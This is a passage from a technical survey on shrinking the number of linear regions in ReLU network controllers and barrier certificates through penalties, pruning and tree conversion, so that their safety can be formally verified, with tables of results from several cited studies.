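The largest reduction is in the spacecraft network with four layers of 8, where the count fell by a factor of about ten with no change in coverage. The paper's text gives 6,218 as the count without a penalty, but its table lists that number under the weakest penalty and gives 6,371 for the unpenalized network. This discrepancy barely changes the factor. The spacecraft network with two layers of 16 has no unpenalized count because verification timed out.

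On the obstacle task, the reduction ranges from 16% to about two thirds. The network with four layers of 8 lost 6% of its coverage, while the other three gained slightly. The weakest penalty raised the count in two of the four networks, from 116 to 119 and from 156 to 170. Such small changes may only reflect differences between training runs, but the table doesn't include the spread between runs, so this can't be checked. Either way, an engineer should not expect a small coefficient to help in every case.

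Other terms of the loss limit how strong the penalty can be. Zhang and colleagues trained the spacecraft network with a penalty weight of 10 and varied the weight of the term that separates safe from unsafe states. All three training runs produced a valid barrier function when this second weight was 100 or 200, and none did when it was 1 or 10.

### Region count and verification time

Fewer regions need not make an MILP verifier faster by the same factor, because the verifier does not list the regions. Yang and colleagues found an approximately linear relationship between the sampled region count and verification time for their tasks and training methods. Their explanation is that the number of feasible on/off combinations largely determines how many branches the solver has to explore.

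The table shows the time in seconds taken by the final, successful verification. "Timeout" means that fine-tuning, which includes earlier failed verifications, exceeded two hours. The signal-to-noise penalty is a method for stabilizing neurons in robust classifiers.

| Task | State variables | No penalty | Weight decay | Signal-to-noise penalty | Activation pattern alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
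| Double Integrator | 2 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 30.0 | 0.9 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 2,597.5 | 12.4 | 393.3 | 11.6 |
| Lane Keep | 4 | 202.4 | 8.0 | 1,540.9 | 1.4 |
| Quadrotor | 4 | timeout | 141.0 | timeout | 2.9 |
| Cart Pole | 4 | timeout | 133.2 | 1,009.1 | 171.5 |
| Point Mass | 4 | 1,216.6 | 61.2 | timeout | 48.2 |
| Robot Arm | 6 | 178.3 | 7.0 | 1,071.8 | 5.5 |
| Robot Dog | 5 | timeout | 1,043.9 | iteration limit | 311.9 |

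Verification was 224 times faster on Unicycle and 145 times faster on Lane Keep with activation pattern alignment. On Quadrotor, the unpenalized run exceeded the two-hour limit, while the penalized network passed its final check in 2.9 seconds.

Speedups of over a hundredfold seem too large to be explained by a four- or fivefold drop in regions alone, probably in part because the verifier has to check several networks at once. To prove that safe states lead to safe states, it evaluates V at the current state, predicts the next state with the dynamics network and evaluates V again there. The reductions in these three parts can multiply, to as much as 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 with the average figures. Lane Keep has linear dynamics and needs no dynamics network, so its speedup must come from the value network alone. The drop in that network's regions may have been much larger than the average.

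A controller is part of the same chain, between the current state and the dynamics. If its number of regions also multiplies with those of the other parts, training it to have fewer regions would speed up a closed-loop check even when the verifier never converts the controller to a tree.

For a verifier that does list the regions, the connection is more direct. Zhang and colleagues report both the number of boundary regions and the run time of their exact verifier:

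| Task and hidden layers | Boundary regions | Run time | Time per region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux (two states), 2 × 256 | 15 | 2.5 s | 167 ms |
| Obstacle, 2 × 16 | 86 | 0.41 s | 5 ms |
| Obstacle, 1 × 128 | 5,778 | 20.6 s | 4 ms |
| Eight-state linear system, 2 × 16 | 3,048 | 11.8 s | 4 ms |
| Spacecraft, 2 × 8 | 2,200 | 9.8 s | 4 ms |
| Spacecraft, 4 × 8 | 4,918 | 60.1 s | 12 ms |

The time per region is similar in most rows. It is much higher for Darboux, a small polynomial benchmark system, because the search tests every neuron of a region to find its neighbours and that network has 512 neurons. At 12 milliseconds per region, reducing the spacecraft network from 6,371 regions to 627 would cut verification time from about 78 seconds to 8. This is an extrapolation, since Zhang and colleagues compared region counts, not run times, for networks trained with and without the penalty.

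### Weight decay and other regularizers

Weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights, is a standard option in training software. In Yang and colleagues' tests, networks trained with weight decay were verified faster than those trained with activation pattern alignment on Double Integrator, Pendulum and Cart Pole, and almost as fast on Unicycle. Weight decay was at its greatest disadvantage on Quadrotor, where verification took 141 seconds, compared with 2.9 for activation pattern alignment. Each time in the table comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

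Yang and colleagues found that weight decay reduced the number of regions in value networks but increased it in dynamics networks. It also led to higher prediction errors and smaller verified safe sets than activation pattern alignment. These mixed results are plausible because weight decay affects regions only indirectly. For example, halving a first-layer neuron's weights and bias does not move its switching line. Weight decay also acts on every neuron throughout training, while activation pattern alignment has no effect on a neuron whose sign is the same at both states.

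The signal-to-noise penalty increased the average number of regions in both kinds of network, although it is meant to stabilize neurons. Yang and colleagues write that it also lengthened verification. Their table supports this for Lane Keep, Point Mass and Robot Arm, but verification was faster with the penalty than with none on Double Integrator, Pendulum and Unicycle. On Cart Pole, verification finished only with a penalty. The average region count therefore does not always predict MILP time on a particular task.

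*An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) compared several other standard training options on surrogate networks, which stand in for a more complicated model inside an optimization problem. It measured linear regions, stable neurons and solver effort. A later paper from the same group, *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026), summarizes the main lessons. An L1 penalty on the weights can make more neurons stable and tighten the bounds in the MILP. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made the optimization problems harder to solve in some settings. An engineer who wants few regions should therefore try weight decay or an L1 penalty first and be wary of dropout.

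### A penalty or a smaller network

A smaller network also has fewer regions. By the estimate mⁿ/n!, cutting a four-input network from 64 to 45 neurons reduces the number of regions fourfold, which is also the average reduction from activation pattern alignment in value networks. Yang and colleagues used the same layer sizes throughout, so their results do not show whether a smaller network without the penalty would have performed as well.

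In Zhang and colleagues' table, choosing a smaller network works at least as well on the obstacle task as penalizing a larger one. The unpenalized network with two layers of 8 neurons has 26 boundary regions and covers 89.5% of the safe states. The network with two layers of 16 still has 98 boundary regions at the strongest penalty and covers only 88.3%. The unpenalized network with four layers of 8 also has fewer regions and slightly higher coverage than the penalized one with four layers of 16.

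In the spacecraft results, the penalty reduces the region count more than shrinking the network does. With four layers of 8 and the strongest penalty, the network has 627 regions, compared with 2,868 for the smaller, unpenalized network with two layers of 8. Both cover 98.6% of the safe states. The smaller network with the strongest penalty has the fewest regions, 418. It therefore makes sense to find the smallest network that performs well enough, then add the penalty if its region count is still above the limit.

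### Region penalties for controllers

No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to apply a penalty on activation patterns to a controller, although the literature is scattered and one may exist. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* explicitly reduces the number of linear regions, but after training and in surrogate models of chemical processes. Plate and colleagues know of no earlier work that explicitly reduced regions in an optimization context, though Yang and colleagues had already done so for an MILP verifier. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* again deals with certificates, not controllers.

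The closest work on controllers, *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (Xie, Karol and Hodgins, 2026), penalizes how strongly the command changes with the state, rather than changes of activation pattern. It trains simulated characters to perform movements such as backflips. In a piecewise-affine controller, this sensitivity is the gain matrix K of the current region. The penalty removes unrealistic high-frequency commands, but smaller gains do not imply fewer regions. In the middle strip of the three-neuron example, switching neuron 3 on increases the sum of squared gains only from 5 to 5.001, so a penalty on this sum would hardly affect neuron 3, even though it doubles the number of regions.

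Of the networks in the two studies, the dynamics models are the most similar to a controller that imitates MPC. Both learn by regression on recorded examples, so adding activation pattern alignment to the imitation loss is straightforward. With reinforcement learning, the penalty would go into the actor's loss, since only the actor needs converting. The penalty would then degrade control rather than prediction accuracy. A small error in the command can have a large effect near an unstable equilibrium, so the engineer has to measure this degradation in the closed loop.

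The choice of states for the penalty matters more for a controller. Reinforcement learning collects states along trajectories, so a penalty on those states mainly removes boundaries where the controller operates and may need them. The converter still has to list the boundaries that remain elsewhere. In the earlier run of the example plant, only neuron 2 switches, and noise of σ = 0.1 would almost never flip neuron 3, so the penalty would act mainly on the upper command limit. We can avoid this by drawing separate states for the penalty uniformly from the domain, without having to run the controller from them. Yang and colleagues trained their value networks on uniformly drawn states.

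State variables with different units need different amounts of noise. A standard deviation of 0.1 may be very small for a position in millimetres and very large for an angle in radians. The engineer can scale each state variable to the same range before adding noise, which serves the same purpose as the normalization Yang and colleagues applied to the training data for their dynamics networks. As with the stability losses, the engineer can leave fixed saturation neurons out of the penalty.

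SEEV's regularizer needs a bigger change because a controller has no level set b = 0 on which to concentrate the penalty. One option is to cluster states from the whole domain and encourage a single activation pattern in each cluster, so the number of clusters would be a rough target for the number of regions. For a continuous-time plant with a known safe set, another option is to use states near the edge of that set, since the invariance check only involves the regions there. This would speed up the check but would not limit the size of a decision tree for the whole domain. Neither version has published results, and activation pattern alignment is simpler to try first.

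## Pruning neurons and weights

After training with a penalty, some of a controller's neurons may be stable over the domain, and others may switch but barely affect the command. Pruning removes these neurons or sets individual weights to zero. If a neuron is provably stable, an engineer can remove it without changing the command at any state in the domain, so earlier tests and proofs still apply. Removing a neuron that switches generally changes the command, so the engineer has to test and verify the controller again.

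### Lossless removal

A neuron that is always off outputs zero, so we can delete it along with its outgoing weights. A neuron that is always on outputs its pre-activation, which is an affine function of the previous layer, so we can fold it into the next layer. For example, neuron 3 of the running example would always be on if its bias were 1.0 instead of 0.5. We could then write the controller with only two neurons:

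u = −0.95 + ReLU(v + 1) − ReLU(v − 1) + 0.015x₁ − 0.03x₂.

This form needs a direct connection from the state to the output, but we can merge always-on neurons without one. Suppose a controller with two state variables has three always-on neurons a, b and c in its first layer. Unless the weight vectors w_a and w_b are proportional, there are numbers α and β with w_c = αw_a + βw_b. The output of c is then α times the output of a, plus β times the output of b, plus a constant, so we can remove c and adjust the next layer's weights and biases to compensate. The first layer therefore never needs more always-on neurons than there are state variables.

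Removing stable neurons reduces the computation per region. The number of linear regions stays the same, because these neurons have no boundary inside the domain. If 16 of the 32 neurons in a one-layer controller with four state variables are stable, the controller has at most 2,517 regions with or without them. Removing them cuts the maximum number of linear programs in a neighbour walk that tests every neuron in every region from 80,544 to 40,272.

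In a deeper network, interval bounds can miss stable neurons. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, used MILPs to find them. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, made the search much faster with an algorithm called ISA. Proving a neuron stable requires an argument about all inputs, but two inputs are enough to prove it unstable, one that turns it on and one that turns it off. ISA therefore rules out the unstable neurons first:

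1. Run the training inputs through the network and record which neurons have been on and which have been off.
2. Solve an MILP for an input that puts as many neurons as possible into a state (on or off) not yet recorded for them.
3. Record the new states and repeat step 2.
4. Stop when no input produces a new state. Every neuron recorded in only one state is then stable.

This takes at most N + 1 rounds for N neurons, and a single run of the solver can handle all of them. In the example with the bias of 1.0, we can start from the state (0, 0), where neurons 1 and 3 are on and neuron 2 is off. The solver finds a state where neuron 1 is off in one round and a state where neuron 2 is on in another. It finds nothing new in the third round, which proves that neuron 3 is always on.

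Serra and colleagues tested ISA on image classifiers. Its median speedup over the earlier method was 83 times on MNIST and 183 times on CIFAR-10. They could remove about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections from MNIST classifiers trained with an L1 penalty too weak to reduce accuracy. The removed neurons were stable over the entire input box, meaning for every image with pixel values between 0 and 1. Conversion also needs this kind of stability.

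### Removing a neuron that switches

In the original example, replacing the ReLU of neuron 3 with zero changes the command by up to 0.07. Replacing it with the identity changes the command only where the pre-activation z is negative, by at most 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. Either replacement removes the neuron's boundary and reduces the number of regions from six to three. An affine function fitted to the ReLU changes the command even less. The function 0.78z + 0.16 differs from ReLU(z) by at most about 0.16 for z between −0.4 and 1.4, so the command changes by less than 0.01.

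The same calculation shows that neurons 1 and 2 should be kept. Even the better of the two simple replacements for either one changes the command by up to 2, a hundred times as much as for neuron 3. Removing neuron 1 would also leave four regions, one more than removing neuron 3.

With one hidden layer and four state variables, reducing the number of unstable neurons from 24 to 20 lowers the bound from 12,951 to 6,196 regions. With several hidden layers, the effect is harder to predict. Changing a first-layer neuron also changes the pre-activations in later layers, which can move the boundaries of later neurons into the domain. The engineer therefore has to count the regions again.

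Shamrai (2025), in *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies*, derives a limit on how much pruning can change the command of a ReLU controller. The limit uses the spectral norm of a matrix, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If pruning changes the weight matrix of layer k by δWₖ, the command at any state changes by at most

Cₖ · ‖δWₖ‖,

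where Cₖ depends on the size of the state, the norms of the other weight matrices and the biases of the earlier layers. The engineer can compute it without running the plant.

The limit can be very loose. If we remove neuron 3, it gives 0.30, while the true maximum is 0.07. If we set only the neuron's weight on x₁ to zero, it gives 0.60, while the true maximum is 0.015. The limit is so high because it uses the norm of the whole output layer, about 1.4, although the output weight of neuron 3 is only 0.05.

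When several layers are pruned, Shamrai adds their separate limits and computes each Cₖ from the unpruned weights. However, in the proof the layers are pruned one at a time, so the later constants should allow for the layers already pruned. Setting a weight to zero can increase a matrix's norm. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has a norm of 1.41, which rises to 1.62 if the −1 is set to zero. Using the larger of each layer's norms before and after pruning avoids the problem. For a small controller, an MILP can instead find the exact largest difference between the original and pruned networks, as Schwan and colleagues do when they compare a network with a baseline controller.

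A small change in the command can still make a controller unsafe, since its effects can build up over many time steps. Shamrai's analysis is theoretical and covers only the command at a single state, not the safety of whole trajectories. Simulating the pruned controller can find failures but cannot rule them out. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on verifying neural controllers, makes the same point about safety-critical systems. The engineer therefore has to repeat the formal checks on the pruned controller.

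### Zeroing single weights

Setting a first-layer weight to zero rotates the neuron's boundary but doesn't necessarily remove it. If we set neuron 3's weight on x₁ to zero, its pre-activation becomes −0.6x₂ + 0.5, and the neuron switches along the horizontal line x₂ = 0.83. This line still crosses all three strips, so the controller still has six regions. If we remove the weight on x₂ instead, the pre-activation becomes 0.3x₁ + 0.5, which is always positive on the box, and three regions remain. The common method of pruning the smallest weights first would remove the weight on x₁ and leave the number of regions unchanged.

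Removing many weights can reduce the number of regions if it makes boundaries parallel or removes a state variable from the hidden layer's inputs. With 32 neurons and four state variables, the bound falls from 41,449 regions to R(32, 3) = 5,489 if no neuron depends on one of the variables. The command can still depend on that variable through a direct linear term, which adds no regions. If each neuron depends on only one variable, with eight neurons per variable, the boundaries form a grid of at most 9⁴ = 6,561 regions.

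Zero weights simplify the linear programs even if the number of regions stays the same, because each constraint has fewer terms. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the number of weights matters. It encloses a nonlinear plant between piecewise-linear bounds and uses MILPs to check it together with its ReLU controller. Computing reachable sets took less than 15 minutes for a car controller with 300 neurons in one hidden layer and fewer than 2,000 weights. It took over 18 hours for a controller with 300 neurons in three layers and about 20,500 weights, used for TORA, a cart on a spring that is moved by a rotating mass. The plants, depths and numbers of time steps also differed, so the weights may explain only part of the difference in computation time.

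Research on pruning and linear regions has mostly aimed for more regions, not fewer. *Getting Away with More Network Pruning* (2023) reports finding no earlier work on how pruning affects the number of regions. It proposes choosing the share of weights to keep in each layer to raise the maximum number of regions, on the conjecture that this improves the network's performance. Someone who wants to convert a controller could use the same theory to choose shares that lower this maximum, but this seems to be untested.

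### L1 regularization

L1 regularization adds the sum of the absolute values of the weights to the training loss, which pushes many weights to or near zero. It also helps stabilize neurons in the first layer. On a box like the one in the example, such a neuron is stable if |b| reaches the sum of its absolute weights, and L1 regularization reduces that sum. More neurons can meet this condition if the penalty leaves out the biases.

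The verification times that Xiao and colleagues reported in 2018 for an MNIST classifier show how much sparse weights and simple pruning could help an MILP verifier. They began with adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately perturbed images, and added one method at a time:

| Training method | Test accuracy | Provable accuracy | Mean solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
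| + L1 regularization | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22.0 s |
| + removal of weights below 0.001 | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
| + ReLU pruning | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |

The first time is not comparable with the others because it comes from only 100 images with a limit of an hour each, while the other rows use 10,000 images and a limit of two minutes. With the shorter limit, the first mean could not have been much above 120 seconds. L1 regularization still clearly helped, since the verifier proved 82% of the images robust within two minutes each with it, compared with 19% within an hour without it. Removing small weights and then pruning ReLUs each cut the time by nearly half, and together they lowered accuracy by 0.06 points.

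Sidrane and colleagues retrained a controller with L1 regularization on the weights of its hidden layers. The network had three hidden layers of 25 neurons, the same shape as their smallest TORA controller. They report a significant speedup in computing reachable sets but give no figure. They call for more studies, including on how the penalty affects control performance, so this is only weak evidence. They also found that solving time depended much more on the binary variables from the network than on those from the plant model. For similar problems, simplifying the controller may therefore help more than simplifying the plant model.

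### The 10% rule and rare states

The last row of the table uses a rule that Xiao and colleagues call ReLU pruning. They replace a neuron's ReLU with zero if the neuron is on for fewer than 10% of the training images, and with the identity if it is off for fewer than 10%. Test accuracy hardly changes, because each replacement affects few images. The rule is still lossy, because even a neuron that is always on or always off for the training images may change state for other inputs.

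In a controller, rarely used neurons may handle the states where mistakes are most dangerous. Suppose we record 100 states from the run of the example plant that starts at (1, 1). Neurons 1 and 3 are on throughout, and neuron 2 is on for only the first eight states. The rule would replace neurons 1 and 3 by the identity and neuron 2 by zero, which leaves a single affine law,

u = 2.015x₁ + 0.97x₂ + 0.025.

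With both command limits gone, the command at the start of the run would be 3.01 instead of 1.01. Emergency manoeuvres have the same problem, since a good controller rarely needs them and they may hardly appear in its training data. Serra and colleagues note a similar effect in classifiers, where pruning does the most damage on inputs that were already hard for the original network to classify.

Drawing states uniformly from the domain avoids this mistake, but the share of states still does not measure a neuron's importance. Neurons 1 and 2 are each in their less common state on 25% of the box, and neuron 3 on 11%, so the rule would remove none of them. The largest change in the command is a better measure because it covers rare states and clearly identifies neuron 3 as the one to remove.

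### Removing neurons only for the verifier

An engineer can also keep a neuron in the controller and replace it with an error interval during verification. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) automates this. For a given set of inputs, the method bounds the output of every neuron in a layer and groups neurons whose outputs stay close to a common value. It then deletes the group and adds the range of its possible contributions to the next layer's biases. The reduced network's outputs include every output of the original, so a safety proof for the reduced network also holds for the original.

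Neuron 3 contributes between 0 and 0.07 to the command, so we can check the saturated law with an unknown extra command w in this range. With w as another variable in each linear program, checking that the box is invariant takes 12 programs instead of 24. The largest possible x₂⁺ is 0.9 and the smallest is −0.907, so the box is invariant for every allowed w and therefore for the original six-region controller. However, the three pieces with an error interval are not an exact conversion, because they give a range of commands at each state.

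The method starts by merging neurons into a very small network, and merges fewer whenever the error is too large for a proof. In one test on an ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance network, the reduced network kept 61% of the neurons, and the average verification time fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds. For a quadrotor near its target altitude, Ladner and Althoff built a reduced controller for a slightly enlarged set of states and could reuse it in 60% of the remaining control steps. In the other steps, the reachable states left this set, and the verifier returned to the full controller.

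Merging too many neurons makes the output ranges too wide to be useful. Ladner and Althoff cite an earlier method that reduced ACAS Xu networks to ten neurons but produced output ranges as wide as 10¹⁷.

### An order of work

A typical pruning procedure consists of training, pruning and retraining. For a controller that has to stay under a region limit, it helps to train with a penalty first and to count regions after each round:

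1. **Penalize.** Train with an L1 or region penalty until the number of regions is close to the limit or control performance starts to fall. Save this controller.
2. **Prune.** Remove the stable neurons exactly. Then rank the others by how much their removal would change the command anywhere in the domain, and remove one or a few from the bottom of the list.
3. **Retrain.** Let the remaining weights adjust. The saved controller can provide the correct commands at states drawn from the whole domain, so this step does not need the plant. Keep the penalty on, because retraining can make stable neurons switch again.
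4. **Recount.** Count the regions of the retrained controller and test it in the closed loop. If it is still over the limit and performs well enough, return to step 2. If it performs too poorly, go back to the last good version and remove a different neuron.

If no neuron left in the ranking has a small effect, training a smaller network to imitate the saved controller may work better than further pruning. Sidrane and colleagues made their two smaller TORA controllers this way. Computing reachable sets took less than four minutes for the 75-neuron controller and over 18 hours for the 300-neuron original. Both controllers met the safety requirement.

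Every retraining step invalidates earlier proofs about the network, including proofs that a neuron is stable, so the exact count of linear regions and the safety proof have to use the final weights.

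## Converting the trained controller and checking the result

After training and pruning, the engineer converts the controller to a tree and counts the leaves. If there are too many, the engineer goes back to training. Otherwise, the engineer must confirm that the tree gives the same commands as the network, because a safety proof for the tree applies to the network only if their commands match.

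### From final weights to a leaf count

1. Fix the weights, using the exact numbers that will run on the machine. If the deployed controller stores its weights in a shorter number format, round them before converting, because rounding moves the region boundaries.
2. Compute lower and upper bounds for every pre-activation over the whole domain, using interval arithmetic first and then linear programs or MILPs for the neurons that are still undecided. Bounds estimated from samples are not enough here.
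3. Delete the neurons that are provably always off and fold the always-on ones into the next layer.
4. Build the tree from the root, starting with the inequalities of the domain, and use linear programs to delete any branch that no state can reach.
5. Compare the number of leaves with the limit. Every open branch that some state can reach ends in at least one leaf, so the conversion can stop as soon as finished leaves and open branches together exceed the limit.

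A low penalty at the end of training can't replace this count, because small regions near the edge of the domain barely affect the penalty.

If a controller is slightly over the limit, the list of regions helps decide what to change. In a network with one hidden layer, removing a neuron's boundary merges each pair of regions that it separates, so the number of regions falls by the number of pairs. In the three-neuron controller, neuron 3 separates three pairs, and neurons 1 and 2 separate two each. Neuron 3 also has the smallest effect on the command, so it is the obvious one to remove.

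### Trees for controllers with discrete actions

Chang and colleagues measured how much conversion speeds up the verification of actual controllers. Their controllers pick the action whose output neuron has the highest score (argmax). They call the converted controller a soft decision tree because each node passes its weighted sum through a sigmoid and compares the result with 0.5. The sigmoid exceeds 0.5 exactly when the sum is positive, so the tree works like an ordinary oblique tree.

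Once the algorithm has made all the splits for hidden neurons, every score is an affine function of the state. If two actions can each have the highest score at a node, the algorithm splits the node where their scores are equal. If only one action can have the highest score, the node becomes a leaf.

Chang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one hidden neuron and three actions, whose scores are 0.001, 0 and ReLU(x₁). The tree first tests whether x₁ ≤ 0 and, if so, chooses action 1. For positive x₁, it chooses action 1 up to x₁ = 0.001 and action 3 above that. Two of the three leaves give action 1, so a verifier only needs to check whether x₁ exceeds 0.001. Encoding the network instead would require an extra variable z for the hidden neuron, with the conditions z ≥ 0, z ≥ x₁, and either z = 0 or z = x₁. In a larger network, the solver has to handle such conditions for every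 hidden neuron at every time step.

The tests used two standard simulated tasks. In MountainCar, the verifier had to prove that the car reaches the top of the hill within T steps from any starting position between −0.11 and −0.1. In CartPole, it had to prove that the pole is within 12 degrees of upright after T steps, for a small range of starting positions and angles. Chang and colleagues trained each network for 10 million steps and do not mention a region penalty, pruning or any other attempt to reduce the number of regions, so their results show the effect of conversion alone.

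Every conversion took less than a minute. Removing unreachable branches was essential, because splitting on every neuron of a network with two layers of 32 neurons would give about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ leaves before the splits between actions. The share of branches removed grew with the number of layers. Trees for CartPole grew faster with network size than those for MountainCar, which the researchers attribute to CartPole having four state variables while MountainCar has two.

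The first attempt at verification covered all T steps at once, using a single formula with T copies of the plant and controller. On MountainCar, this took more than 60,000 seconds when T exceeded 38 for a network with one hidden neuron, and when T exceeded 64 for the equivalent three-leaf tree. On CartPole, no controller could be verified for more than 10 steps within this time. A useful tree can hardly have fewer than three leaves, so a low region count does not by itself make long horizons tractable.

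A recursive method covered more steps. It computes a rectangle that contains every state reachable after one or two steps, then starts again from that rectangle. Each problem contains only one or two copies of the controller, but the rectangles also include unreachable states, and this error can build up. Verification was up to 21 times faster with the tree than with the network over 200 steps of MountainCar, and up to twice as fast over 25 steps of CartPole. The tree's advantage was larger for networks with more layers.

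### Why the speedups differ

Chang and colleagues did not test what causes the gap between 21 and 2. The larger trees for CartPole probably account for some of it. Network size may also contribute, because converting a small network removes fewer variables from the solver's problem. The CartPole networks with detailed timings have one or two layers of 8 neurons, while the MountainCar example has two layers of 32.

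Conversion simplifies only the controller, so the solver must still handle the plant's equations. MountainCar's equations are linear except for one cosine, which the researchers enclosed between straight lines. CartPole's equations contain sines, cosines, products and a quotient. If the solver spent half its time on the plant, eliminating the time spent on the controller would only double its speed.

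Both figures are the largest speedups, not averages. They come from comparing two encodings of the same controller in one in-house solver, and Chang and colleagues left a fuller comparison with leading verification tools to future work. They also did not test whether networks trained for few regions would gain more. Such networks would have smaller trees, but this would help little if the plant model takes most of the time.

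### Checking that the conversion is exact

Chang and colleagues prove that the tree and the network choose the same action at every state if both break ties the same way. The proof applies to the algorithm in exact arithmetic. An implementation can still contain mistakes, and a linear-programming solver can wrongly classify a very thin region as empty. The tree takes longer to evaluate as the network gets deeper. The researchers propose to verify the tree but run the network, so any mismatch between the two matters.

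Comparing outputs at random states quickly finds large errors but can miss small ones. Suppose a converter places the boundary of neuron 2 at v = 1.001 instead of v = 1. The tree then uses the wrong law on only 0.025% of the box, and there is a 78% chance that 1,000 random states all miss this strip. Testing states just on either side of each boundary in the tree is more reliable. At v = 1.0009, for example, the tree's command is 0.0009 too high, far more than a rounding error.

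If the controller has continuous commands, the engineer can also compare neighbouring laws directly. They must agree on their shared boundary, so where a single neuron switches, their difference must be a multiple of that neuron's pre-activation. In the three-neuron controller, with neuron 3 on, subtracting the middle strip's law from that of the strip v > 1 gives

(1.025 + 0.015x₁ − 0.03x₂) − (0.025 + 2.015x₁ + 0.97x₂) = −(v − 1),

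which is −1 times the pre-activation of neuron 2, as it should be. With the misplaced boundary, the two laws would differ by 0.001 where they meet. A tree with discrete actions has no such continuity, but where one action gives way to another within a linear region, their scores must be equal.

The regions also have to cover the domain. In a tree, every state follows some path, so a gap can arise only if the converter deletes a branch that some state can reach. Each correct deletion has a short proof in which a weighted sum of the branch's inequalities gives a contradiction. The branch deleted from the example tree requires v ≤ −1 and v ≥ 1, which together imply 1 ≤ −1. A separate program can check these sums using exact fractions. The partial trees that Orfanos and Lelis built from 100 episodes would fail this check.

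For a plain list of regions that don't overlap, we can check that none is missing by adding up their volumes. The six regions of the example have areas of 0.911, 0.089, 1.667, 0.333, 0.978 and 0.022, which sum to 4, the area of the box. If the smallest were missing, the sum would be 3.978. Volumes are hard to compute with many state variables, so the engineer can instead check that every face of every region lies either on the edge of the domain or against other regions in the list.

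To prove that the tree and network are equal, the engineer can check one leaf at a time:

1. Take a state inside the leaf, run the network there and record the activation pattern.
2. Compute the gain matrix K and the constant k from the weights and this pattern, and compare them with the law stored in the leaf.
3. Go through the layers in order and use a linear program for each neuron to prove that its sign is the same throughout the leaf.

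If every leaf passes and the leaves cover the domain, the two controllers are identical on that domain, apart from the solver's numerical tolerance. The example needs at most 18 linear programs. Alternatively, an MILP can confirm that the largest difference between the two controllers' commands is zero.

Even a correct tree can differ slightly from the network when it runs, because the computer rounds at every layer. For a continuous command, the verifier can account for this with a very small error interval. With discrete actions, a rounding error near a tie can change which action is chosen, so the verifier should treat both actions as possible wherever their scores are almost equal.

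### The plant, the property and the edge of the domain

An exact tree describes only the controller, so a safety proof also needs a model of the plant and a property to check. The three-neuron controller keeps the example plant inside the box. If the command acted three times as strongly, so that x₂⁺ = 0.8x₂ − 0.3u, the same controller would move the state (1, −1) to x₂ = −1.12, outside the box, even though the tree would still be exact.

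The network may also be only one part of the controller. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a controller with several ReLU networks, only one of which runs at each step. A pre-processing stage converts the position from Cartesian to cylindrical coordinates. The network computes five scores, one for each manoeuvre, and a post-processing stage turns them into a command. A tree for one of these networks has tests that are linear in the cylindrical coordinates but not in the Cartesian ones, and it does not cover the choice of network. The engineer has to include these stages in the model.

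A conversion restricted to the domain is not valid outside it. For example, if the bias of neuron 3 is 1.0, the neuron is always on in the box, and we can replace its ReLU with the identity. But at the state (0, 3), which is outside the box, the neuron is off, and the network outputs a command of 1 while the simplified controller outputs 0.96. The error grows with distance from the box.

If the verifier proves that the box is invariant, a state that starts in the box stays there as long as the plant behaves like its model. Otherwise the machine needs a check that detects when the state leaves the box and switches to a backup controller. Chang and colleagues avoid the need for this check by converting the network on the whole state space, but their trees may then have leaves that no relevant state reaches.

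### Region-by-region verification in 2025

The most recent detailed results on checking a ReLU network region by region are for safety certificates rather than controllers. In November 2025, *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* introduced a verifier for a continuous-time plant, dx/dt = f(x). The certificate is a network h that must be positive at every initial state and negative at every unsafe state. The verifier must also prove that no trajectory leaves the set where h ≥ 0.

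In a linear region with h(x) = w·x + b, the vector w points towards higher values of h. A trajectory cannot leave the set through this region if

w·f(x) ≥ 0 at every state in the region where h(x) = 0.

The paper proves that, under mild assumptions on h, the set is invariant if and only if this holds in every region where the boundary h = 0 passes through the interior or runs along a face. An earlier exact method from 2023, whose condition SEEV also uses, must also check combinations of regions that meet at a boundary point. If ten regions meet there, the earlier method may have to check up to 1,023 combinations, while the new condition applies to at most ten regions.

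To find a region on the boundary, the verifier repeatedly halves the segment between an initial state and an unsafe state. It then moves to neighbouring regions through the faces that h = 0 crosses. This search finds every boundary region if the boundary is connected. If a safe set surrounds an obstacle, its boundary may have an inner and an outer part, and a search that starts on one would miss the other.

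For a linear plant, a linear program finds the smallest value of w·f(x) in each region. For a nonlinear plant, a numerical optimizer first looks for a violation. If it finds none, a solver called dReal tries to prove that none exists. A single violation shows that the certificate is invalid, whereas the 2023 method can only confirm valid certificates.

The researchers tested 24 certificates for four plants. The new method proved 17 valid and seven invalid. The 2023 method confirmed five, all for the plant with two state variables, and otherwise gave no answer or ran out of memory. Where both methods finished, the new one was up to 30 times faster, although it was slightly slower in one case. The table shows some of the results:

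| Plant (state variables) | Hidden layers | Boundary regions | Time to list regions | Time to check invariance | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 (2) | 1 × 96 | 146 | 93 s | 0.7 s | valid |
| Complex (3) | 1 × 96 | 2,584 | 416 s | 20 s | valid |
| Linear4d (4) | 1 × 16 | 308 | 8 s | 0.1 s | valid |
| Linear4d (4) | 1 × 48 | 8,762 | 9,913 s | 6 s | valid |
| Linear4d (4) | 2 × 24 | 11,522 | 22,561 s | 10 s | invalid |
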